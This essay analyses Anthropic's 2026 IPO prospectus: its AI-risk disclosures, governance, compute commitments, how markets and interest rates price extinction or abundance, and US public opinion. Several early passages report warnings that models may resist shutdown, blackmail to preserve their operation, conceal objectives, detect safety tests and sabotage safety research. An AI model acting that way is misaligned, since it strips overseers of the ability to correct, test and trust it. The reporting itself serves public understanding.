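CBS News counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. SpaceX's earlier filing had about 38 in 277 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. These page counts are less informative than the passages on AI itself, because much of any prospectus is repetition and most of Anthropic's 93 pages concern ordinary matters such as competition, suppliers and lawsuits.

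The most famous warning, and one of the vaguest, is Anthropic's statement that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times. Nolan and CBS News quote the phrase as risks "to humanity" instead. Nolan adds that Anthropic acknowledged concern about this even "within our organization". The company said it tries to reduce such risks, but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful".

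Anthropic was much more specific about models that resist control, warning that they might "resist shutdown", "conceal or manipulate information", or resort to blackmail to "preserve the model's continued operation or access". Its researchers had already seen some of this in controlled tests, where increasingly autonomous models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information. Anthropic also cited the recent security incidents as examples of what can happen when AI acts autonomously.

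On recursive self-improvement, Anthropic said that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a model with hidden goals could undermine the work meant to detect them. It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". In the September draft, which Reuters saw before publication, it also wrote that models may detect when they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

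These risks compound one another. If a company uses an older model to help write a safety test for a newer one, the older model could be subtly flawed and the newer one could recognise the test, so the company could wrongly conclude that the newer model is safe. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports a further warning that AI-assisted research could make capabilities advance faster than safety measures.

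Anthropic also told investors that it might be impossible to insure against a catastrophe, writing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover the damage. Insurers normally price a risk from past losses and spread it across many customers whose losses are mostly independent. They have little experience of AI accidents, and a single model's failure could harm thousands of customers at once. The warning matters to shareholders because Anthropic would have to pay for whatever its insurers didn't cover.

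### September's statements beside October's text

In September, before the prospectus was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would present the possible end of civilisation as a risk factor. Comparing the prospectus with what people at Anthropic said that month makes the answer clearer.

| Subject | Statements in September | Wording given to investors |
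|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Evan Hubinger: a chance of over 10% within ten years | AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks" if not developed responsibly |
| Controlling superintelligence | Hubinger: the company does not yet have a plan | "no assurance that our efforts will be successful" |
| Autonomous attacks | Dario Amodei: a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
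| Speed | Amodei: a slowdown of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk | New models may arrive too fast to evaluate and safeguard properly |

The September statements include probabilities, dates and an admission about the company's own readiness, all of which are absent from the quoted passages of the prospectus. Those passages use "could" and "may", which commit Anthropic to almost nothing about likelihood.

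Anthropic also told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue, and described a "continuous and overlapping" series of launches as part of its business. *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report in Dagens PS, sets this beside Amodei's 12 September call to slow down and the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. Anthropic said the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones. The distinction is coherent, but a reader of Amodei's essay might not have guessed that his call left so much room for new products.

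The State of AI, a website, argued in September that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that the prospectus would change this because the company's officers and directors would have to sign it. Anthropic did become less definite about extinction when the consequences of discussing it increased.

### Extreme candour or understatement?

Nolan and much of the press saw Anthropic's prospectus as startlingly frank, but Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read it as an attempt to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as a prosaic problem. He also thought the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

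He is right about extinction. The phrase "if not developed and deployed responsibly" doesn't identify who the developer is. It also implies that a responsible developer could avoid the danger, and Anthropic presents itself throughout as one. An investor could easily conclude that the threat comes from other companies. Hubinger, by contrast, had said that his own employer takes the problem seriously but doesn't know how to solve it.

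His complaint that the prospectus makes alignment sound prosaic is less convincing. A company that wanted to sound normal would hardly volunteer that its products might blackmail people, hide their objectives and corrupt the research meant to keep them safe. These passages describe fairly precisely how Anthropic could lose control of one of its own models without noticing.

Anthropic disclosed little about the cost of safety. In the September draft, it called the work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear, and explained that safety competes for limited funds with computing power and expensive staff. It gave no figure, though Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic had reported earlier that month that safety work took up roughly 6% of its research computing in a sampled week in July.

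Judging by the text, Anthropic was candid about how its models could cause harm, but evasive about how likely it thinks the worst outcome is and whether the company could prevent it.

Liability may explain much of this pattern. Investors can sue if a rogue agent damages a customer's systems and the share price falls, so Anthropic has a strong reason to describe rogue agents in detail. If AI caused human extinction, no investors would be left to sue, and a vague sentence is enough to show that the company mentioned the subject. A number would be harder to defend. Directors who signed a 10% estimate would have to show that they believed it and had some basis for it, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on one figure. But a company that wanted to reassure investors would also have preferred a vague sentence, so readers can't tell from the wording whether liability or reassurance mattered more.

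Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more awkward legally for Anthropic than the probability he gave. A lawyer for shareholders could argue that Anthropic described a problem as a possible future failure when its head of alignment science says it already exists. Anthropic could reply that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, that it is working on the problem, and that Hubinger said all this in public, where any investor could read it. That reply would probably be strong, but it relies on an employee having been blunter than the company.

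### Who controls the companies

Neither company gives its new shareholders much power to enforce its promises. Musk controls SpaceX through shares with ten votes each, which also let him elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. But in thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' special share lasts until fewer than three of them remain in the group for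 90 days in a row, and then a 450-day transition begins.

This arrangement could help safety because shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic release a model that its founders consider dangerous, but it also means they can't vote to stop a release. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the company's aim of balancing shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects and its public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation that fails to strike this balance, but in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People who might die in a catastrophe can't sue on this ground unless they meet that shareholding requirement.

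The companies also depend on each other. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX's AI business, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. Musk, who publicly endorsed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, therefore earns money when Anthropic trains and runs more AI.

### The amended filings and the share sale

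Anthropic left several important figures blank in October, including its third-quarter results, and added most of them in an amended filing on 2 November. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, but the company went from a profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also lists new text on AI safety among the additions.

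The amendment filled in a table of contractual obligations that Anthropic had left blank in its first draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing. Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the same pace, though Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

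For an ordinary investor, this is a more pressing danger than extinction. It also bears on Anthropic's safety promises, because many of its cloud contracts require payment whether or not it uses the computing power. A long pause in releasing models would cut revenue while most of the bills still had to be paid. A developer with these commitments needs something like the abundance it describes to pay for its data centres.

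On 10 November Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share for its share sale. Eight days later it settled on $83 and increased the number of shares from 825 million to about 980 million. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. All six supply AI companies with chips or computing power.

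| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| First trade | $150 | $111.50 |
| Raised in the base offering | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Valuation at the offer price | About $1.77 trillion | About $1.5 trillion, fully diluted |
| Implied or claimed market | $28.5 trillion | $40 trillion |

A fully diluted valuation includes shares that don't exist yet but that employees and others have rights to. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) used the fully diluted valuation, while existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. At the first trade, 34% above the offer price, the fully diluted valuation was about $2 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms that the $81.3 billion IPO was a record.

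Amodei used both framings while selling the shares. In the video for the roadshow, the company's pitch to investors, he said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully and run a viable business. On the morning of the listing, he spoke of "very real risks" and said the aim was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing", according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

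That day Anthropic's CEO also made a firmer promise than any the press had found in the prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". In October thezvi had understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not pace the frontier alone, and that every step except admitting outside evaluators would require the whole industry to move together.

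Anthropic set the price the evening before Amodei made the promise, so it can't have influenced what the first investors paid. The promise was also easier to make outside the prospectus, because someone who sued over it would normally have to prove that Amodei misled investors knowingly or recklessly, which is much harder than a claim over the prospectus under Section 11. The promise wasn't empty, since Anthropic announced 11 days later that it would delay training its next model.

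### OpenAI's confidential draft

OpenAI also sent the SEC a confidential draft prospectus in June. By the end of September, Altman had signalled that OpenAI wouldn't go ahead with the listing because of mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The explanation is plausible, since OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the same week after poor results in safety tests. But it also had financial reasons to wait, because its losses had deepened in the second quarter while Anthropic made a small operating profit.

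While OpenAI's draft stays confidential, outsiders cannot compare the company's public warnings with what it would tell investors under Section 11. A company must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before its roadshow begins, and Anthropic set its price range exactly 15 days after its public filing. If OpenAI revives its plans, outsiders may therefore have only about two weeks to read its account of the risks before it starts asking investors for money.

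## How investors price catastrophe and abundance

Investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic in November 2026, above the range the company had first proposed, although its prospectus warned of existential risks. They could believe the warning and still buy. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has little reason to swap Anthropic shares for shares in a supermarket chain, because both would be worthless if it did.

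### Extinction and relative prices

Suppose a government bond and a share in an AI company each cost $100, and each will make a single payment in ten years. Investors then become convinced that there is a 10% chance of human extinction before the payment date. Nobody would be able to collect on either asset after extinction, so each loses 10% of its value and the two still have the same price. A 10% chance that regulators close the AI company would lower only the share's price, because the bond would still pay.

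| | No danger | 10% chance of extinction | 10% chance that regulators close the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the bond | $100 | $90 | $100 |
| Price of the share | $100 | $90 | $90 |
| Bonds that one share buys | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that extinction would set the return on both stocks and bonds to -100%. Fund managers mostly choose between assets, and their clients compare them with other fund managers, so a danger that affects every asset equally gives them no reason to change what they hold.

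Both prices in the example fall because investors can still choose to spend their money now. But an extinction warning may also raise shareholders' profit expectations. If it convinces them that the company will earn 11% more in the 90% of cases where people survive, the share price returns to about $100. An investor who had thought of AI as a slightly better search engine might raise their profit forecast by far more than 11%.

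The relative price of two assets also stays the same only if both pay on the same date. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1.05% a year. If that rate continued, a payment due in five years would lose 5% of its value, and one due in twenty years would lose 19%. Most of the profits investors hope Anthropic will make are years away, so a real fear of extinction should hurt its shares more than those of a company that already pays large dividends.

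### Catastrophes that hit one company

A smaller disaster can lower an AI company's relative share price more than one that would kill its shareholders, because shareholders who survive would have been better off with other investments.

- **Liability:** People harmed by a rogue agent can sue, and Anthropic has warned that insurers might not cover a catastrophe. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its victims would bear most of the loss, so even a perfectly informed share price would leave out much of the harm.
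- **Regulation:** A rule that delays a new model reduces revenue, while Anthropic still has to pay for most of its computing power.
- **Forced shutdown:** The US government has already ordered the suspension of all access to two of Anthropic's models, in June 2026. A permanent order could make the shares nearly worthless without affecting most other companies.

Shareholders could also gain much less than they had hoped from a company's success, even if it brought abundance to the public. Chow and colleagues point out that a government might nationalise a company that developed transformative AI, or the company might have promised to give away profits above some limit.

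### The interest-rate test

Economists have looked for beliefs about AI in interest rates as well as share prices. In the standard formula, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

*r* = *ρ* + *x* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is impatience, *x* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Lenders want compensation for waiting and for the chance that they won't be alive to collect. They also want more if they expect to be richer, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then.

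The table assumes impatience of 1% and a gamma of 1.5.

| Expectation | Impatience | Extinction risk | Gamma times growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| 2% growth, 10% extinction risk over a decade | 1% | About 1% | 3% | About 5% |
| 10% growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 15% | 16% |

Expecting either catastrophe or abundance should raise long-term real interest rates, but by very different amounts. Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk would add about 1 percentage point, while expected growth of 10% a year would add 12. Chow and colleagues define the good version of transformative AI as growth above 30% a year, which would push the real rate to about 31% with a gamma of 1.

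In the post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low 30- to 50-year real interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely for decades or that markets were badly wrong about it. When Halperin looked again on 31 March 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75%. He said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thought this was strong evidence against 30% economic growth any time soon, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates.

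The test is therefore much better at detecting extreme abundance than extinction risk. Many estimates of the US natural rate, the real short-term rate once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) checked whether AI could explain the increase. They added up the changes in four estimates over the three-day windows around AI model releases and found total declines of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained. Investors could still have changed their minds about AI between releases, which this method would miss.

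### Does the formula work?

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds and with forecasts for 89 countries. In their comparisons of changes over time, a one-percentage-point increase in expected growth was associated with an increase of about half a point in real rates, on average. This supports a positive link, but changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in rate changes.

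The evidence on extinction is less direct, because economists have had to study people who expect to die while everyone else lives. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both groups invested less when they expected shorter lives, but they could still leave money to their children, which nobody could do after an extinction. It is also unclear whether ordinary savers would respond the same way to a warning from an AI company.

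The growth term also has problems. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a related exception: if AI keeps inventing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay valuable to them however rich they get. They would then have no reason to save less, and rates wouldn't have to rise.

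Uncertainty pushes rates down, because people save more when they might end up poor. A fuller version of the formula subtracts half of gamma squared times the variance of growth. If the standard deviation of growth were 20 percentage points, this would take 4.5 points off the rate, more than four times what the 10% extinction risk adds. Rates could therefore be low even if investors held quite strong beliefs about AI.

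Share prices are even harder to interpret. Ignoring the extra return that investors want for taking risks, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the difference between the interest rate and the dividend growth rate. With 2% growth and the 4% interest rate in the first row of the table, the price is 50 times the dividend. At 3% growth, the interest rate rises to 5.5% and the price falls to 40 times the dividend. Faster growth can therefore lower the average share price, although the result reverses if gamma is below 1. A company that captures much of the new growth could still do very well.

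### Bond yields around AI model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how investors react when AI companies release new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. It measures how US government bond yields, the yearly returns buyers get at current prices, changed from six weeks before each release to six weeks after.

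Bond yields fell, although the simple formula predicts a rise under both the catastrophe and abundance framings. The average decline was more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds and lasted about six weeks.

To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times using random dates within each year. If releases had no effect, a result this extreme over the three weeks either side of a release would happen about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the many types of bond they checked. Over six weeks either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

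They then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. After 17 releases, forecasters expected general AI sooner, and after 13 they expected it later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that suggested faster AI progress. They didn't rise around the other 13, perhaps because even those releases raised some people's expectations of what AI could eventually do.

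An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that pay on the same date should keep the same relative price if the only change is in the chance of extinction or of a post-scarcity world where nobody needs the money. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the relative price had moved for bonds of about nine years or longer, so a change in the chance of either outcome can't be the whole explanation.

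In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi considered, each release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that estimate would fall by a total of 2.93 points. Investors would need to have put the yearly chance at no less than 2.93%, or about 26% over a decade, before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call some of the model's assumptions implausible.

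### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Several economists have proposed reasons why yields could fall even when investors expect faster growth. One is inequality. If AI enriches shareholders while threatening the wages of people who mainly hold safe savings, the second group may save more. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Maresca (2025) had used a different model, in which expectations of AI pushed rates up because households competed to accumulate wealth before it arrived. The predicted effect on rates depends heavily on what people expect AI to do to their own incomes.

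*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) calls the fall in yields a puzzle. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This would fit the inequality explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

Public finances offer another explanation. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economist Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, argues that faster growth makes US government debt safer because tax revenue rises with incomes, while much government spending doesn't. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change around AI releases in the cost of insuring against a US government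 default, which one might expect to fall if the debt had become safer.

Professional investors have noticed this research. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* concluded that AI may be "bond-bullish" over the medium term, even if it raises growth later. PIMCO manages bonds for its clients, so this conclusion suits its business, but it is also a reasonable reading of the evidence. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a newer model in which interest rates rise moderately while people save heavily because they are unsure about the boom. The model leaves out the dangers of AI.

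Bond yields therefore provide some evidence that investors think AI could change the whole economy, but they don't show whether investors expect it to go well.

### Share-price reactions in 2026

Shares in other companies fell sharply after some of Anthropic's announcements. On 3 February 2026, days after Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude do legal and other office work, Thomson Reuters and RELX, which both sell legal databases, fell about 16% and about 14%. On 20 February, Anthropic announced a tool that scans code for security flaws, and the security company CrowdStrike fell about 8%. Three days later, IBM fell about 13% after Anthropic described how Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many IBM customers still use.

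In each case, Anthropic had announced products without warning of extinction. Investors apparently thought that Claude would take business from these companies or force them to lower their prices. The falls in share prices are evidence that investors took Claude's abilities seriously.

Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 index of large US companies or in chipmaker Nvidia's share price around model releases. Investors may already have expected most releases, or some companies' gains may have offset others' losses.

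Researchers usually measure how investors react to news with an event study. They estimate how a share's price normally moves with the market, then calculate how far the price departed from that pattern on the day of the news. If a share normally moves twice as much as the market, and it rises 5% on a day when the market rises 1%, 3 percentage points of the rise are unexplained.

An event study can't separate investors' reactions to what a model can do from their reactions to how the company framed it, because investors learn about both at once. Investors who became more optimistic on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview could have been responding to the flaws the model had found, to the restricted access, or to both. To separate the effects, a researcher would need two announcements of equally capable models, one with a warning and one without.

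An essay published by Citrini Research on 22 February 2026 came closer to pure framing, because it announced no new product. It imagined a memo from June 2028, in which companies had replaced office workers with AI, consumers had stopped spending and firms had responded by buying still more AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘What will our kids do?’*, wrote that the essay had "rocked the markets". But it appeared the day before IBM's fall, so investors had product news to react to as well. In the Mercatus Center interview, the host said only that the market had "allegedly" responded. Halperin thought the essay's economics were inconsistent, because someone has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces.

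Nobody can do an event study of how the September warnings affected the value of Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither company's shares were publicly traded then. People were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic that month, and its first trade in November put it at about that level. The warnings therefore didn't stop Anthropic from reaching that valuation, but they might have raised its value, lowered it or made no difference.

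The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day it announced its training delay is also ambiguous. Investors might have welcomed the extra caution, but they also had METR's estimate that the company was progressing faster, which sounds like good news about future products.

### What investors said in September 2026

*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) was published on 10 September, two days before Amodei called for slower development. Peck reported what four people in finance thought of that week's extinction warnings. When she asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, answered "No". He said that whether a company might end civilisation didn't really come up in his meetings.

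Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, thought the warnings might even help, because if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to spend money on AI to defend themselves. He also said that a company wants attention before a share sale. The argument about defense makes sense for hacking, where AI also helps defenders. It works less well for extinction, since buying more AI from Anthropic won't protect a customer if nobody can control the next model.

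The investor Paul Kedrosky said that opinions were "all over the map". Some investors feared that talk of doom would encourage the White House to take a stake in an AI company. If the government took 10% without paying, existing shareholders would lose 10% of their claim on the company's profits. Investors could avoid this danger by owning something else, so it is the kind listed in the last column of the first table.

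Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, was far more worried about operational or security failures than about the end of humanity. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, which crashed millions of computers with a faulty software update in July 2024. Its shares fell about 11% that day.

These four people aren't a representative sample, and Sarma and Singh are analysts rather than investors. They also spoke before Anthropic published its prospectus. But their answers are broadly consistent with the pricing argument, since investors can ignore extinction when choosing shares and still care a lot about anything that would hurt one company. Jobs seemed to bother some investors more personally. Lichtenberg reports that at a Morgan Stanley conference in March, investors most often asked one of the bank's analysts what their children would do.

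## How the framings affect public opinion

Unlike investors, members of the public can't avoid many of AI's dangers by buying other shares, but they can vote for a slowdown or oppose a data centre in their town. By late 2026, many Americans wanted to do both. The companies' warnings and promises may have contributed to this, but so may many other factors.

### Expectations, feelings and demands

Reports on public opinion often mix up what people expect AI to do, how they feel about it, and what they want done. Someone can expect job losses and still be excited about AI, or fear it and still want the US to build it before China does.

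The longest series of polls is on how people feel about AI. Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

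| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Almost all of the overall increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The extinction statement came out in that period, but ChatGPT also spread and GPT-4 launched then. The total has hardly changed since, and the small movements could be due to chance. Pew surveys a standing panel of adults, and its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a sample of 5,119 for a February 2026 survey. Even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

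Expectations about AI's effect on jobs have worsened more recently. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. Mint's *73% of young Americans fear AI will mean fewer jobs* reports that the survey ran from 22 to 28 June and that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% among adults under 30.

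Polling by Gallup and Bentley University found a similar change. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that about 39% of adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, after two years of improving attitudes. Only 9% thought it does more good than harm, according to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*. Attitudes worsened even though familiarity with AI grew. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 70% called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about it, up from 64% in 2024.

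About half of Gallup's respondents chose neither harm nor good. Quinnipiac University gets more negative answers partly because it asks a different question, which is whether AI will do more good or more harm "when it comes to your day-to-day life". In March 2026, 55% answered "more harm", up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 55% are answers to different questions, so they don't contradict each other.

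CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans mostly want to slow AI down without stopping it, based on a survey of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. Many respondents expected medical breakthroughs and thought the US had to develop AI faster than China. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

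### After the September warnings

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation post and Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. It found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In those six months, Claude Mythos Preview was withheld, Hugging Face was attacked, and the most widely read extinction warnings so far appeared.

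People who already expected AI to make their own lives worse may regard extinction as a separate problem. Quinnipiac also asked respondents whether they worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm by themselves, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Amodei has warned about both, but the September debate was mainly about losing control of AI, so the public hasn't just adopted the laboratories' priorities.

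In the poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These demands go much further than the voluntary accord the White House had announced the day before.

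### The distraction argument

Some critics think extinction warnings make people afraid of the wrong thing. Meredith Whittaker, for example, complained in June 2026 that the real dangers of AI were already present. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in 2024 that a focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru went further and called the extinction narrative a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

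A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the same case, saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Britain's House of Lords told policymakers not to let apocalyptic concerns distract them, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument so that they could check each step. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

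- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

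Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion by their figures, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives in many industries were prominent in policy debates long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes.

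They also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. Someone who starts reading about AI because of extinction may go on to read about biased hiring software. Part of their evidence comes from Erich Grunewald's 2023 essay *Attention on existential risk from AI*, from which they report that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose. But they concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer who removes bias from training data may do nothing to make a superintelligence safer.

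This analysis is useful, but it dismisses the first effect too quickly. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning that AI could kill everyone, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, so alarm about AI helped to create at least one AI company. Uuk also has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The point about attention applies better to newspaper readers than to legislators, because a parliamentary committee has limited time and any day it spends on superintelligence leaves less for other issues.

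### Testing it on 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction argument on members of the public in 2024. Two included only Americans (3,000 in February and 4,800 in June), and one in May included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Hoes and Gilardi recruited all participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

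Hoes and Gilardi assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening text, one group on extinction, one on present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one on AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

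If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, people who read about extinction should rate these harms lower than people who read nothing. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Average change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
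| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would have a big impact | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

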